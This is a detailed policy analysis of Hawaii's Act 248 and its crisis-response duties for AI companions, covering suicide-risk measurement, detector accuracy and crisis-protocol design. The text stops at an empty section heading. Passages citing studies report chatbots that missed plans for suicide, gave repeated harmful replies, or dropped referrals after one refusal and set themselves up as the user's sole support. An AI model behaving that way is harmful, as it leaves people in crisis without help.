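# Hawaii's Act 248: crisis-response duties and the ban on AI companions posing as mental health professionals

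## What Act 248 requires and who must comply

Act 248, a 2026 Hawaii consumer protection law, requires companies that offer AI companions to the public to prepare for users who mention suicide or self-harm. These companies also may not have a companion indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental health care.

In everyday terms, an AI companion is a chatbot that people use more for company than for tasks. It remembers earlier conversations, asks how the user is doing, and carries on something like a friendship or a romance by text or voice. Some companions are separate apps, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. Others are part of a larger service, such as a social network. In testimony for a House hearing on March 24, 2026, Kris Coffield of the Imua Alliance, a Hawaii group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, cited a 2025 survey by Common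 Sense Media. It found that 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions and 33% had used them for social interaction or relationships (Hawaii State Legislature, *SB3001 HD1 Testimony CPC 03 24 26*, 2026).

The law began as Senate Bill 3001 (SB 3001), which entered the Senate on January 23, 2026. It went through seven versions: the original, two Senate drafts (S.D.), three House drafts (H.D.) and a conference draft (C.D.), written by members of both chambers to settle their differences. Both chambers passed the conference draft, *A Bill for an Act Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), on May 6. Governor Josh Green signed it on July 14 (Green, 2026, *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*), and it took effect the same day.

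Operators had 69 days between final passage and the start of their duties. Google had asked for a year to prepare in its statement for the February 10 Senate hearing, which is in the same file as Tolentino's *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Every draft between that hearing and the conference committee delayed the duties until July 1, 2027, but the committee removed the delay. Only the annual report to the state starts later, on January 1, 2028.

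### The five duties

Subsection (c) of the Act holds the duties that protect users of every age. An operator, meaning roughly the company behind the companion, must:

1. adopt a crisis protocol, that is, a procedure for how the companion responds to prompts about suicidal ideation (thinking about, considering or planning suicide) or self-harm, with reasonable efforts to refer the user to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line;
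2. measure users' suicidal ideation and their risk of self-harm, and do so with "evidence-based methods";
3. not cause or program the companion to indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care;
4. take reasonable measures to keep the companion from passing for a human while a user is seeking or receiving crisis help;
5. take reasonable measures to keep the companion from encouraging the user to cause serious bodily injury to another person.

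When an operator knows or is reasonably certain that a user is under 18, the act adds protections, including reminders that the user is talking to a machine and limits on sexual content.

The fourth and fifth duties require only "reasonable measures", and the referral in the crisis protocol requires only "reasonable efforts", so a single bad reply does not by itself breach them. The second and third duties are not qualified in this way. Outside subsection (c), the operator must also give clear notice that the companion is AI whenever a reasonable person would take it for a human. Breaking any of these rules is an unfair or deceptive act or practice under state consumer law.

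### Is the product an AI companion?

All of this depends on a definition with one outer condition and three inner ones. The system must be "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user", and it must do so by three behaviors:

- keeping information from earlier sessions, along with the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and keep the user engaged;
- asking emotional questions that the user did not invite and that go further than answering a prompt;
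- sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins the three features with "and", so on an ordinary reading a system with only two of them is not an AI companion, and its maker has none of the Act's duties. Most close cases will probably depend on whether the system asks uninvited questions. Many chatbots remember their users and will discuss a divorce for weeks if the user keeps bringing it up, but fewer raise the subject themselves.

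It isn't always clear which questions count as uninvited. If a chatbot messages a user at breakfast to ask whether they feel less lonely today, that surely counts. But suppose a user complains about work, and the chatbot gives advice and then adds, "And how are you holding up?" The question follows a prompt but goes beyond responding to it, which seems to fit the definition. The Act also doesn't set a minimum number of such questions, so one in a thousand conversations might or might not be enough.

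The word "designed" raises another problem because it refers to the maker's purpose, not the effect on the user. Mick Tobin, co-founder of the youth-led advocacy group Young People's Alliance, objected to similar wording in a related bill. In the March 24 file, he argued that a very friendly chatbot may foster emotional dependence even if its makers only meant it to be helpful. Such a company can argue that the relationship was a by-product. The state would presumably respond by citing the company's marketing, its instructions to the model and its reasons for adding memory.

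Hawaii also has an unusual rule about the word "and". Under section 1-18 of the Hawaii Revised Statutes, *"Or", "and"*, each of the two words "has the meaning of the other or of both." Courts have not applied this mechanically. The notes to the section list one decision that read "and" as conjunctive, another that read "or" to mean "and", and a third that found the use of "and" "not necessarily decisive". A 2013 proposal, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Construction of Laws*, would have given both words their dictionary meanings, but the rule is still in the code.

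The three behaviors seem to describe one kind of product, so the state would have difficulty arguing that any one of them is enough. Memory alone, for example, is an odd way to simulate a relationship. Even if that argument succeeded, the product would still have to simulate a relationship, so a shopping assistant that remembers shoe sizes would not be covered.

### How the Act came to cover companions only

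For most of the legislative process, the bill was much broader, covering any "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning software open to the public that primarily simulates human conversation. The bill as introduced exempted six kinds of product: tools for developers or researchers, features within other software, services on a narrow topic, products for business use, voice assistants in consumer devices, and systems that a business uses only internally.

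The original bill contradicted itself on embedded chatbots. One sentence included systems integrated into a social media platform or another application, but the second exemption excluded any feature inside software that was not itself a conversational service. Google asked the Senate to resolve this by deleting the language that included integrated systems. In its February 10 statement, Google said the bill should not cover features such as the generative AI that helps people find new places in Google Maps or Gemini's summaries of long documents in Google Docs. S.D. 1 deleted the language on integrated systems and kept the exemption. S.D. 2 kept both decisions, and H.D. 1 added a seventh exemption, for customer service bots.

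The exemption for embedded features covered both tools that summarize documents and chatbots that befriend teenagers. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit, told the House committee on March 24 that it would exempt Google Gemini and Meta AI. In the same House file, Tobin made the same point about Meta AI on Instagram and about Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, which Tobin said Snapchat could call a mere feature of a social media app. The next version of the bill, H.D. 2, had no exemptions.

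That brought in businesses whose chatbots had drawn no complaints. Their responses are in the April 1 hearing file, which opens with the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's *Testimony of the Department of the Attorney General* (2026). Charter Communications, the state's largest broadband provider, asked for exemptions for narrow subjects, commercial products, internal tools and customer service. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected that the bill now covered nearly all chatbots, whether they simulate companionship or handle customer feedback, and asked for language like that of the seven exemptions to be restored. Google made the same request. The Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game publishers, asked for game characters to be excluded. The Legislature made none of these changes in H.D. 3.

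The conference committee then changed what the bill regulates rather than its exceptions. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) lists 17 amendments, including one that replaces "conversational artificial intelligence services" with "AI companion" throughout.

| Version | Systems covered | Exemptions | Guests count as users | An operator is one who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
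| As introduced | Conversational AI services, including integrated ones | Six | Yes | "develops or makes available" |
| S.D. 1 and S.D. 2 | Conversational AI services | Six | No | "develops or makes available" |
| H.D. 1 | Conversational AI services | Seven | No | "develops or makes available" |
| H.D. 2 and H.D. 3 | Conversational AI services | None | No | "develops or makes available" |
| C.D. 1 (the Act) | AI companions | None | No | "develops and makes available" |

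Charter and CTIA got most of what they wanted this way, because a bot that explains a phone bill does not simulate a relationship. Critics of the embedded-feature exemption got it removed. People who confide in ordinary chatbots lost out. Jaisimha had quoted OpenAI's October 2025 figures, which showed that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users, or 0.15%, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicide planning or intent. If ChatGPT is not an AI companion, the crisis duties do not apply to those conversations.

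Some public descriptions still reflect the earlier, broader bill. On the day of final passage, Hawai'i House Democrats' *Hawaiʻi State Legislature Passes SB3001 CD1* announced protections for "conversational artificial intelligence services". The Act's purpose clause also refers to "conversational and companion-style" systems. That phrase might support coverage in a close case, but it cannot replace the definition.

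### Is the company an operator?

The duties apply only to an "operator", a person who "develops and makes available an AI companion to the public." All six earlier versions of the bill had "develops or makes available". C.D. 1 changed "or" to "and", which may matter a good deal.

A dating site might license a finished companion from a supplier and offer it to members under its own name. Under the old wording, both firms would be operators, the supplier because it developed the companion and the site because it made it available. The new wording, read literally, may cover neither. The site did not develop the companion, and the supplier could argue that it does not make the companion available to the public because it sells only to other businesses. The companion would then have no operator, and no one would be required to have a crisis protocol for its users.

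A court would have several reasons to avoid that result. Section 1-18 lets it read "and" as "or". The Act also provides that an app store or search engine that "merely provides access" to a companion is not an operator for that reason alone, a provision that would be pointless if making a companion available were never enough to make someone an operator. The conference committee's report does not list the change of word among its amendments, unless it falls under the last item, "technical, nonsubstantive amendments".

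The deployer also has a decent argument, because the Legislature enacted "and" after six versions of the bill had used "or". The sentence about app stores is left over from the earlier wording and may no longer serve a purpose. On balance, a firm that only deploys someone else's companion has a real defense, but it would be risky to base a business on it. The defense weakens with each change the firm makes to the companion, because the Act does not define "develops", and a company that writes the companion's personality, decides what it remembers and sets when it sends messages has arguably developed it.

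Model developers, the companies that train the large general-purpose models on which others build, have firmer protection. Under subsection (g), the Act creates no liability for them when the violation comes from a system that a third party developed to provide a companion. But a model developer that builds its own companion and offers it to the public is an operator like any other.

The Act applies to operators of any size, with no minimum number of users or amount of revenue. Its definition of an operator does not require a presence in Hawaii. The phrase "in the State" appears only in the summary printed below the bill, which carries a notice that it is not legislation.

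### Is the person a user?

A "user" is a person who has or generates an account or profile to use a companion. The original bill also counted people who came as guests or through temporary accounts. Google objected in its February statement that a company can meet the requirements only when the user has logged in, and S.D. 1 no longer counted guests. In the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* (2026), the Senate committees described this change as "clarifying" the definition.

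Google's objection is sound for some of the rules, because a company can hardly offer parents control over account settings if their child has no account. The objection is weak for the crisis referral, which depends on what a person has just typed rather than who they are.

Guests still have some protection despite the omission, because some of the duties don't mention users. The ban on indicating that a companion is designed to provide professional care applies regardless of audience, and the general notice that the companion is AI depends on what a "reasonable person" would believe. But the crisis protocol concerns "user prompts". An operator serving both members and guests could comply with the letter of the Act by building a protocol that works only for people who have signed in, though this would be an odd design and more work than one protocol for everyone.

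The Act also doesn't define "profile". A companion that remembers people between sessions must keep a record tied to each of them, even if they never chose a password, and someone with such a record arguably "has" a profile. However, the Legislature's removal of temporary accounts suggests otherwise.

### Four products

A company that offers the public a dedicated companion app, with a character that remembers users, asks after their feelings and talks about their lives, is clearly an operator and owes all five duties. It might avoid them by switching off the uninvited questions while keeping the memory and the affection, if "and" in the definition is given its ordinary reading. The company would then benefit from a cosmetic change. The state's best reply would be to cite section 1-18 or prove that the questions still occur.

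A general assistant with memory is the hardest product to classify. It keeps preferences and past conversations, which meets the first condition, and it will discuss a user's private life at length, which probably meets the third. The dispute would be over whether it asks uninvited questions and whether it is designed to simulate a human-like relationship. Google told legislators that it had developed Gemini to help prevent "the simulation of human-like relationships", which is close to denying that the Act's outer condition applies. But Google was describing Gemini's protections for users under 18 and did not address how it behaves with adults, so the same assistant might be clearly outside the Act when a child uses it but open to dispute when an adult does. The Act's wording also doesn't settle whether an assistant is covered if a user instructs it to act as a boyfriend and it plays along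 for months, since the user has designed that relationship at least as much as the company has.

A chatbot inside a social network is no longer exempt because it is part of a larger service, and it faces the same test as a separate app. By Tobin's account, Snapchat pins My AI to the top of every teenager's chat list, My AI remembers conversations across sessions, and children treat it like a friend. Tobin also described such chatbots as "marketed as replacements for friends". This is an opponent's description, but if accurate, it meets the memory part of the test and is some evidence for the design part. It does not establish that My AI asks unprompted emotional questions, and on the ordinary reading, the Act does not cover My AI unless it does. If My AI does ask them, the operator is the company that built it into the network and offers it there, even if the underlying model came from elsewhere.

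The last product is a small firm's companion app that runs on a purchased model. Coltrane Kubo of Aidgentic, a company that sets up AI tools for small businesses, opposed the bill on behalf of such firms. Kubo argued in the February file that safeguards against harmful output are part of the model, so a firm building on top of it cannot guarantee its output. Holding that firm liable, Kubo said, is like blaming a website builder for a flaw in the browser. The Legislature kept the opposite arrangement. Subsection (g) protects the company that sold the model, and it describes the third party's system as one the third party "developed", so the small firm can hardly claim that it only deploys the system.

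Kubo's point about guarantees is weaker against the Act than it might seem. For most of the outputs at issue, the firm has to take reasonable measures, not promise that no harmful reply will ever appear. Some of these measures are within its reach, such as screening messages for signs of crisis before they get to the model. The duty to measure risk by evidence-based methods is a heavier burden, because it makes no allowance for reasonable effort and applies equally to a three-person firm and to Google. Many of the businesses Kubo had in mind will never face that duty, though, because an app that only books appointments or answers questions about stock does not simulate a relationship and so is not an AI companion under the Act.

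## Measuring a user's risk of suicide or self-harm

The second duty in subsection (c) requires an operator to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm." The Act does not define any of these terms, name a test, set a level of accuracy or assign an agency to approve methods.

Most of this requirement predates the conference committee. Coffield's testimony on H.D. 1 already listed evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation among the bill's requirements. That testimony is in the March 24 House file that opens with a statement from the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). The conference committee added the risk of self-harm. This addition widens the duty, although the Hawaii State Legislature calls it a clarification in the committee's report. Some people injure themselves with no wish to die, and a method that measures only suicidal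 thoughts can miss them.

### One user or the whole service?

The line could mean that an operator must assess each user's risk during the conversation. The operator would then need a system that checks users' messages often enough to catch a change and returns a result in time for the companion to act on it. The line could also mean that an operator must measure how common talk of suicide or self-harm is across its service. The operator could do this by having clinicians label a random sample of conversations and then calculating a rate with a margin of error, without having to change any user's conversation.

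The word "measuring" gives the service-wide reading some support. Subsection (e), on the annual report, refers to protocols to "detect" prompts about suicide, and lawmakers could have used the same word in (c)(2) if they had wanted detection there. In the Act's findings, the Hawaii State Legislature also favors avoiding the "mandatory collection of data by technology companies", although its example is identity documents for age checks.

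The individual reading is stronger, though. A person, unlike a service, can be at risk of self-harm. The neighboring clause requires a crisis protocol, which can't help a user whose distress the companion hasn't noticed. The annual report also has no place for a rate of suicidal ideation, as one would expect if the duty were meant to produce one. Assessing individual users and then checking a sample of the results is safest for an operator because it covers both readings.

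On either reading, (c)(2) requires operators to use a certain kind of method, so an operator does not breach it merely by failing to recognize one user's distress. The state would have to show that the operator used no method or that its method lacked evidence. Compliance therefore depends largely on what the evidence for each method covers.

### Clinical questionnaires

Questionnaires have been used the longest. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale uses a person's answers about suicidal thoughts and behavior to rate their severity, from a passive wish to be dead up to a plan or an attempt. It is designed so that different assessors reach the same result for the same person.

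The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) are shorter. Four yes-or-no questions cover recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt, and one "yes" makes the screen positive. A fifth question follows: "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself right now?" A "yes" makes the result acute. Researchers have validated the ASQ on medical patients.

Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form, is even shorter. Respondents rate how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being "better off dead or of hurting yourself in some way", from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The item covers both suicide and self-harm, as Hawaii's phrase does, but a score of 2 does not show which applies.

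*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) used two of these instruments with adult users of Sona, a wellness chatbot. In a general group of 624 people, 13% scored at least 1 on item 9, as did 20.5% of a second group of 650, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Clinicians then tried to telephone everyone who had screened positive. Of the 22 people in the first group who then answered the ASQ, seven screened positive and none was having suicidal thoughts at that moment, so item 9 evidently flags many people who are not having suicidal thoughts when clinicians reach them.

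These results apply only partly to companions. Sona showed the PHQ-9 as a fixed form, and the chatbot did not reword or score it. Clinicians asked the ASQ questions themselves, and Glasner and colleagues write that a version users complete inside a chatbot would need its own evaluation. A companion that puts item 9 into a flirtatious chat changes the question, the setting and who appears to be asking, so an operator could not simply assume that the form's results still apply.

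A form completed at sign-up soon goes out of date. Suicidal thoughts rise and fall within a day and can lead to an attempt within minutes, according to the research cited in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*. Some people also deny having suicidal thoughts. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a 2003 finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their final conversations.

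### Classifiers that score messages

A classifier scores a single message by how closely it resembles talk of self-harm, without asking the user anything. The operator chooses the score above which it will act. Several model companies sell or give away such classifiers as moderation services, but they designed them to catch content that breaks their rules, not to assess a person's risk of suicide or self-harm.

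Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, tested how well different methods separate high-risk posts from the rest and how well they distinguish four levels of risk. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from the Reddit forum r/SuicideWatch into levels based on the Columbia scale: no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts, active thoughts with signs such as a method, and an attempt or imminent danger. The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its flags that are right. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.86 at separating the two upper levels from the two lower ones. Its average score across the four levels was 0.40, mainly because it put too many posts in the highest level, including 21 of the 54 that expressed passive thoughts.

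Language models that worked from the psychiatrist's written instructions did better, with a best average of 0.56, but no method scored above 0.33 on passive thoughts. The language models also had some advantage in the comparison, because the same psychiatrist wrote the scale, the labels and the instructions. Krishnan and colleagues tested only English and did not test chat, so their results are weak evidence of how well these methods would work for a companion whose users write in Hawaiian Pidgin.

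Cost doesn't have to keep a small firm from using such a model. The most accurate one cost $1.05 per 1,000 posts. At that price, a firm with 100,000 weekly users who each send 50 messages a week would pay about $5,250 a week to screen every message, and less if it screened conversations instead.

A much simpler tool, a list of words and phrases, can also detect suicide-related language fairly well. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* describes a test of such a list on 171,468 phone entries by 22 people aged 13 to 18. Trained raters had marked 749 entries as related to suicide. The list caught 86% of them, and 57% of the entries it flagged were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, caught the same share but raised many more false alarms.

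A classifier that scores one message at a time can miss risk that is clear only from earlier messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the only large audit of real conversations here, used a language model to screen 20,000 sessions with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Of the 800 sessions the model flagged, Ash's own classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and found real talk of suicide or self-harm in 80, though the chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those. Even if all 456 catches were genuine, the classifier found only 85% of the real cases in the flagged group. One user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colors for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not react because no single message mentioned self-harm.

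### Language models that judge whole conversations

A language model can instead read the entire conversation and a set of written criteria, then return a verdict or a level of risk. It can connect a private code to its explanation twenty messages earlier. The results look very good. In the table, sensitivity is the share of real cases that a method catches, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly does not flag.

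Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) tested a two-step system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. A small classifier reads each message together with the conversation so far. A reasoning model then checks the messages it flags to weed out metaphors, exaggeration and accounts of past troubles.

| Study | Method | Material | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
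| Stamatis and colleagues | Language model reads the session | 600 random real sessions | 6 of 6 | 589 of 594 (99.2%) |
| Glasner and colleagues | Language model reads the transcript | 367 expert-labeled dialogues | 58 of 58 | 307 of 309 (99.4%) |
| Areias and colleagues | Classifier, then reasoning model | 662 simulated conversations | 91% for self-harm | 100% for self-harm |

The sensitivity estimate for the model that audited Ash rests on only six real cases, so the true figure could be as low as 54%. The Sona test left out borderline cases, because its comparison group contained only conversations with no warning signs. Sona's model also reads a transcript only after the conversation has ended, which is soon enough for a clinician to make a follow-up call but too late to change the companion's next reply. For disclosures during a conversation, Sona relied on instructions to the chatbot.

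The weakness in the third row is that a language model played the users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians gave such simulated users mixed ratings for realism. The paper mainly examines VERA-MH, an open-source test that scores whether a chatbot notices signs of suicide risk, asks about them and guides the user to human care. Across 90 simulated conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and a language model applying the same rubric agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The test measures the chatbot rather than its users, so it can't satisfy (c)(2) by itself. But an operator could run it cheaply before launch, and the results would help show that the operator's method works.

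### Long conversations and indirect hints

Areias and colleagues found no loss of accuracy as conversations grew, but their longest category was 19 turns or more, and a user may talk to a companion every night for a year. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that it still had to make its safeguards reliable in long conversations and that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

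The company has since worked on both problems. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% where the signs were spread over several conversations. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

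*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test for Hawaii because it included actual companion apps. It tested Character.AI, Replika and four general chatbots in 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each. The simulated users either had passive suicidal thoughts or had begun to plan. Three Character.AI characters fully recognized the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about passive thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about planning, where the danger is greater. GPT-5.5 fully recognized the risk in at least 98% of each kind of conversation.

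Part of that fall may come from the scoring. A conversation did not count as fully recognized if the chatbot missed even one message about a plan, and this rule mostly affects the planning conversations. Liao and colleagues also judged recognition from the replies, so they could not see whether a hidden classifier had raised an alarm. But GPT-5.5 was scored by the same rule and its recognition rate did not fall, and an alarm that doesn't change the reply does little to help the user. Recognizing the risk also did not guarantee a safe answer. Grok 4.3 recognized the risk in 85% of its conversations and still gave repeated harmful replies in most of them.

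Risk is harder to detect when users hint at it than when they state it. In a test centered on users with delusions, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) found that chatbots offered about half as many safety interventions when users spoke indirectly, an average of 1.55 against 2.89. *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* suggests that general-purpose models also overlook people who reveal their risk only through the information they ask for. An operator whose evidence comes only from explicit statements has not shown that its method works for users who reveal their risk indirectly.

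### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when what it detects is rare. The 0.15% figure that Jaisimha quoted to lawmakers comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It is an estimate for a single week and counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it excludes people who only hint and those whose thoughts are passive. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

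Suppose a companion service has 100,000 weekly users and the same rate, so 150 of them show explicit signs. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 135 of the 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people. Only about 12% of the 1,134 people flagged show explicit signs.

| Users with explicit signs | Specificity | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
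|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 95% | 135 | 15 | 4,993 | 3% |
| 0.15% | 99% | 135 | 15 | 999 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 99.9% | 135 | 15 | 100 | 57% |
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 900 | 100 | 99 | 90% |

The real studies fit this pattern. In the random sample of Ash sessions, 1% contained talk of suicide or self-harm, and 6 of the model's 11 flags were right. At ChatGPT's lower rate, only about 15% of flags would be right with the same accuracy. A companion service probably falls between the two, since people use it for emotional talk more often than ChatGPT but less often than Ash.

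It is hard to distinguish a specificity of 99% from one of 99.9% in a small test. Sona's model was correct in 307 of 309 cases, so its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 97.7% to 99.8%. For the service with 100,000 users, that range means between about 200 and 2,300 false flags a week.

More frequent checking produces more false flags. If the 1% error rate applies to each conversation and a user has one conversation a day, about 7% of users would be falsely flagged within a week, assuming the errors are independent. That is about 6,800 people instead of 999. An operator that quotes an accuracy figure should therefore state whether it applies to a message, a conversation or a user.

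The service-wide reading of (c)(2) has the same problem. An operator that only counted its flags would report that 1.13% of its users were at risk, more than seven times the true rate. It could correct for known error rates, but if the specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, the same number of flags would imply a rate of about 0.04% instead of 0.15%. Having clinicians label a random sample is more reliable but takes a lot of reading, because only about one in 600 users would show explicit signs.

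### Setting the threshold

With a lower threshold, a system flags more people who are at risk and more people who are not. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag. If responding does B units of good for someone at risk and C units of harm to someone who is not, it helps on balance when the probability that the flag is correct exceeds C/(B + C).

For a referral, C is small. Someone who was only joking sees a hotline number and may be annoyed. If that does a hundredth as much harm as a needed referral does good, the operator should refer whenever the chance of real risk is above about 1%. The detectors that are right 12% and 3% of the time both pass this test on average, but strictly it applies to the least certain person flagged, whose chance may be well below the average. Hawaii's Act requires reasonable efforts at a referral and nothing more intrusive, so a low threshold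 suits it.

A companion that gives a hotline number whenever a user sounds sad may teach that user to hide their sadness. Krishnan and colleagues argue that too weak a response can miss the short time in which help saves lives, while too strong a response can lead to an unwarranted involuntary evaluation or take away a place where the person felt safe to talk. They therefore want systems to measure degrees of severity instead of raising a single alarm, so that the response can be proportionate. Each needless referral also adds to the total that the operator must report to the state from 2028.

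Calling an emergency contact or sending the police is justified only if the flag is more than 50% likely to be correct, assuming a mistaken intervention does as much harm as a correct one does good. At the 0.15% rate in the table, only the detector with 99.9% specificity exceeds that threshold, and only slightly. It is better to use one threshold for the referral and a second check before anything more intrusive. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the 135 correct flags and rejects 95% of the 999 false ones. About 122 correct and 50 false flags remain, so 71% are right. The second check also misses another 13 or so people at risk, who should at least have received the referral. The gain will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, as two language models reading the same transcript might.

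Clinicians served as Sona's second check. Its two trials produced 365 alerts, and clinicians typically began trying to reach the person within about 12 minutes. They reached 31% of the people with alerts in the first trial and 42% in the second. One case led to a police welfare check, where the person denied any intent to die. Several participants told Glasner and colleagues that the contact had reassured them, but some were surprised by it, including people who remembered the app's notice that a clinician might call.

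## Responding to a user in crisis

Subsection (c)(1) of Act 248, formally the Hawaii Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026), requires the operator's crisis protocol to cover "user prompts regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm." The protocol must include reasonable efforts to make a crisis referral.

### The terms of the duty

The Act requires an operator to "adopt" a protocol, so the operator must settle on a procedure in advance. Using a purchased model that happens to give good answers doesn't meet this requirement by itself. The Act doesn't require the operator to publish the protocol or have a clinician approve it. It also doesn't expressly require the operator to follow the protocol, but a company that wrote one and never installed it would have a poor defense, because the protocol must be one for the companion to use when it responds.

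The word "regarding" makes the trigger broad enough to cover not only a user who wants to die but also, on its face, a novelist planning a character's death, a student asking about suicide rates and a woman whose brother has started cutting himself. The protocol doesn't have to treat them alike. One line about where to find help is probably enough for the novelist, while the sister needs advice on supporting her brother and a number that either of them can call. A protocol that only covered users speaking about themselves would be hard to defend, since the clause has no such limit.

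Under the Act, the protocol "includes but is not limited to" the referral, so an operator that only provides a phone number could face the objection that its protocol is incomplete, although the Act names no other element. The Hawaii Office of the Governor's *Gov. Green Signs Legislation to Support Kūpuna Care and Strengthen AI Protection* describes a duty to develop "comprehensive response protocols", but the Act does not use the word "comprehensive".

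An operator should not meet the "reasonable efforts" standard if its companion never mentions a hotline because the operator instructed it not to step out of a romance.

The Act does not require an operator to alert a parent when a user is in crisis, even if it knows that the user is a child, though parents do get tools to manage screen time and account settings. The operator also has no duty to call emergency services, have a person review the conversation, or find out whether the user contacted the crisis service. The Act doesn't forbid any of these steps, so each is the operator's choice.

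### A working protocol

The operator first has to decide which service to name. 988, the national suicide and crisis line, is the obvious default and takes both calls and texts. Hawaii also has its own line, Hawaii CARES, and the Act allows any appropriate crisis service. A text option matters for users who are deaf or whose family might overhear a call. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a 2026 scoring system for apps, awards points for ease of access and for suiting the user's location and language, among other things. In one test conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers for both the United States and the United Kingdom. A companion that knows its user is in Hilo can give only the numbers that work there.

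Some users distrust 988 itself. One participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study with chatbot users and mental health professionals, said that 988 had checked their location, which felt like an invasion of privacy. Other users called generic referrals dismissive or out of reach. The professionals generally favored sending people to human care because they thought a language model's output was too unpredictable in a crisis. But one of them warned that giving only a phone number could make people feel "the AI is hanging up on them". A better first reply acknowledges what the user has said, asks whether they are safe, and then gives the number.

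The companion must then continue the conversation, redirect it or end it. Ending it is usually the worst choice, because the user may have no one else to talk to at that hour. A 2026 systematic review, *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, cites a study in which safety features harmed users by cutting off conversations at critical moments. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) argues for keeping the conversation open when the user sees the chatbot as their best available help. It adds that the chatbot should still explain that human support is more reliable, and should recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objects.

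Talking to a chatbot does not have to replace talking to people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbot support among people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health concerns, describes a user who sorted out their thoughts with a chatbot before raising them with a human therapist.

Role-play makes it harder to continue the conversation. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment* gives the example of a chatbot that has spent months as a young person's zany alien friend and suddenly turns into an authority figure when it detects risk. The change may jar the user just when they need to feel heard. A companion could keep its name and warmth but stop the story, though none of these studies tested this.

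Many users will refuse the referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 general chatbots, run in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused referrals up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

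Chatbots that kept repeating the referral did not always ask about the user's safety. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about it in 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was almost as persistent with referrals, asked in 90.7%. The four Claude models seldom repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. The chatbots that dropped the referral soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. This is a particular danger with AI companions, which operators design for that role.

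Repeatedly referring a user to a helpline has drawbacks too. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used AI in a mental health crisis, complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline." That person then went to sleep, as did 16% of all respondents after their AI conversation, though for some of them sleep may have been a good outcome.

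The Act requires efforts to give "a response" with a referral, so one referral per episode probably satisfies it. A sensible protocol would repeat the referral when the danger seems to have grown or the user returns to the subject, and continue the conversation without it in other replies. Since a companion remembers earlier sessions, it can also check on the user the next day.

Finally, a company has to decide when to involve a person. Sona had clinicians who could telephone users within minutes, but most companion companies have no such staff. Having an untrained moderator read the transcript would delay help and intrude on the user without adding much skill. For these companies, the best way to involve a person is to hand the user over to a crisis line. They should call the police only when the danger is immediate and the evidence is strong.

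### How companions and general chatbots respond

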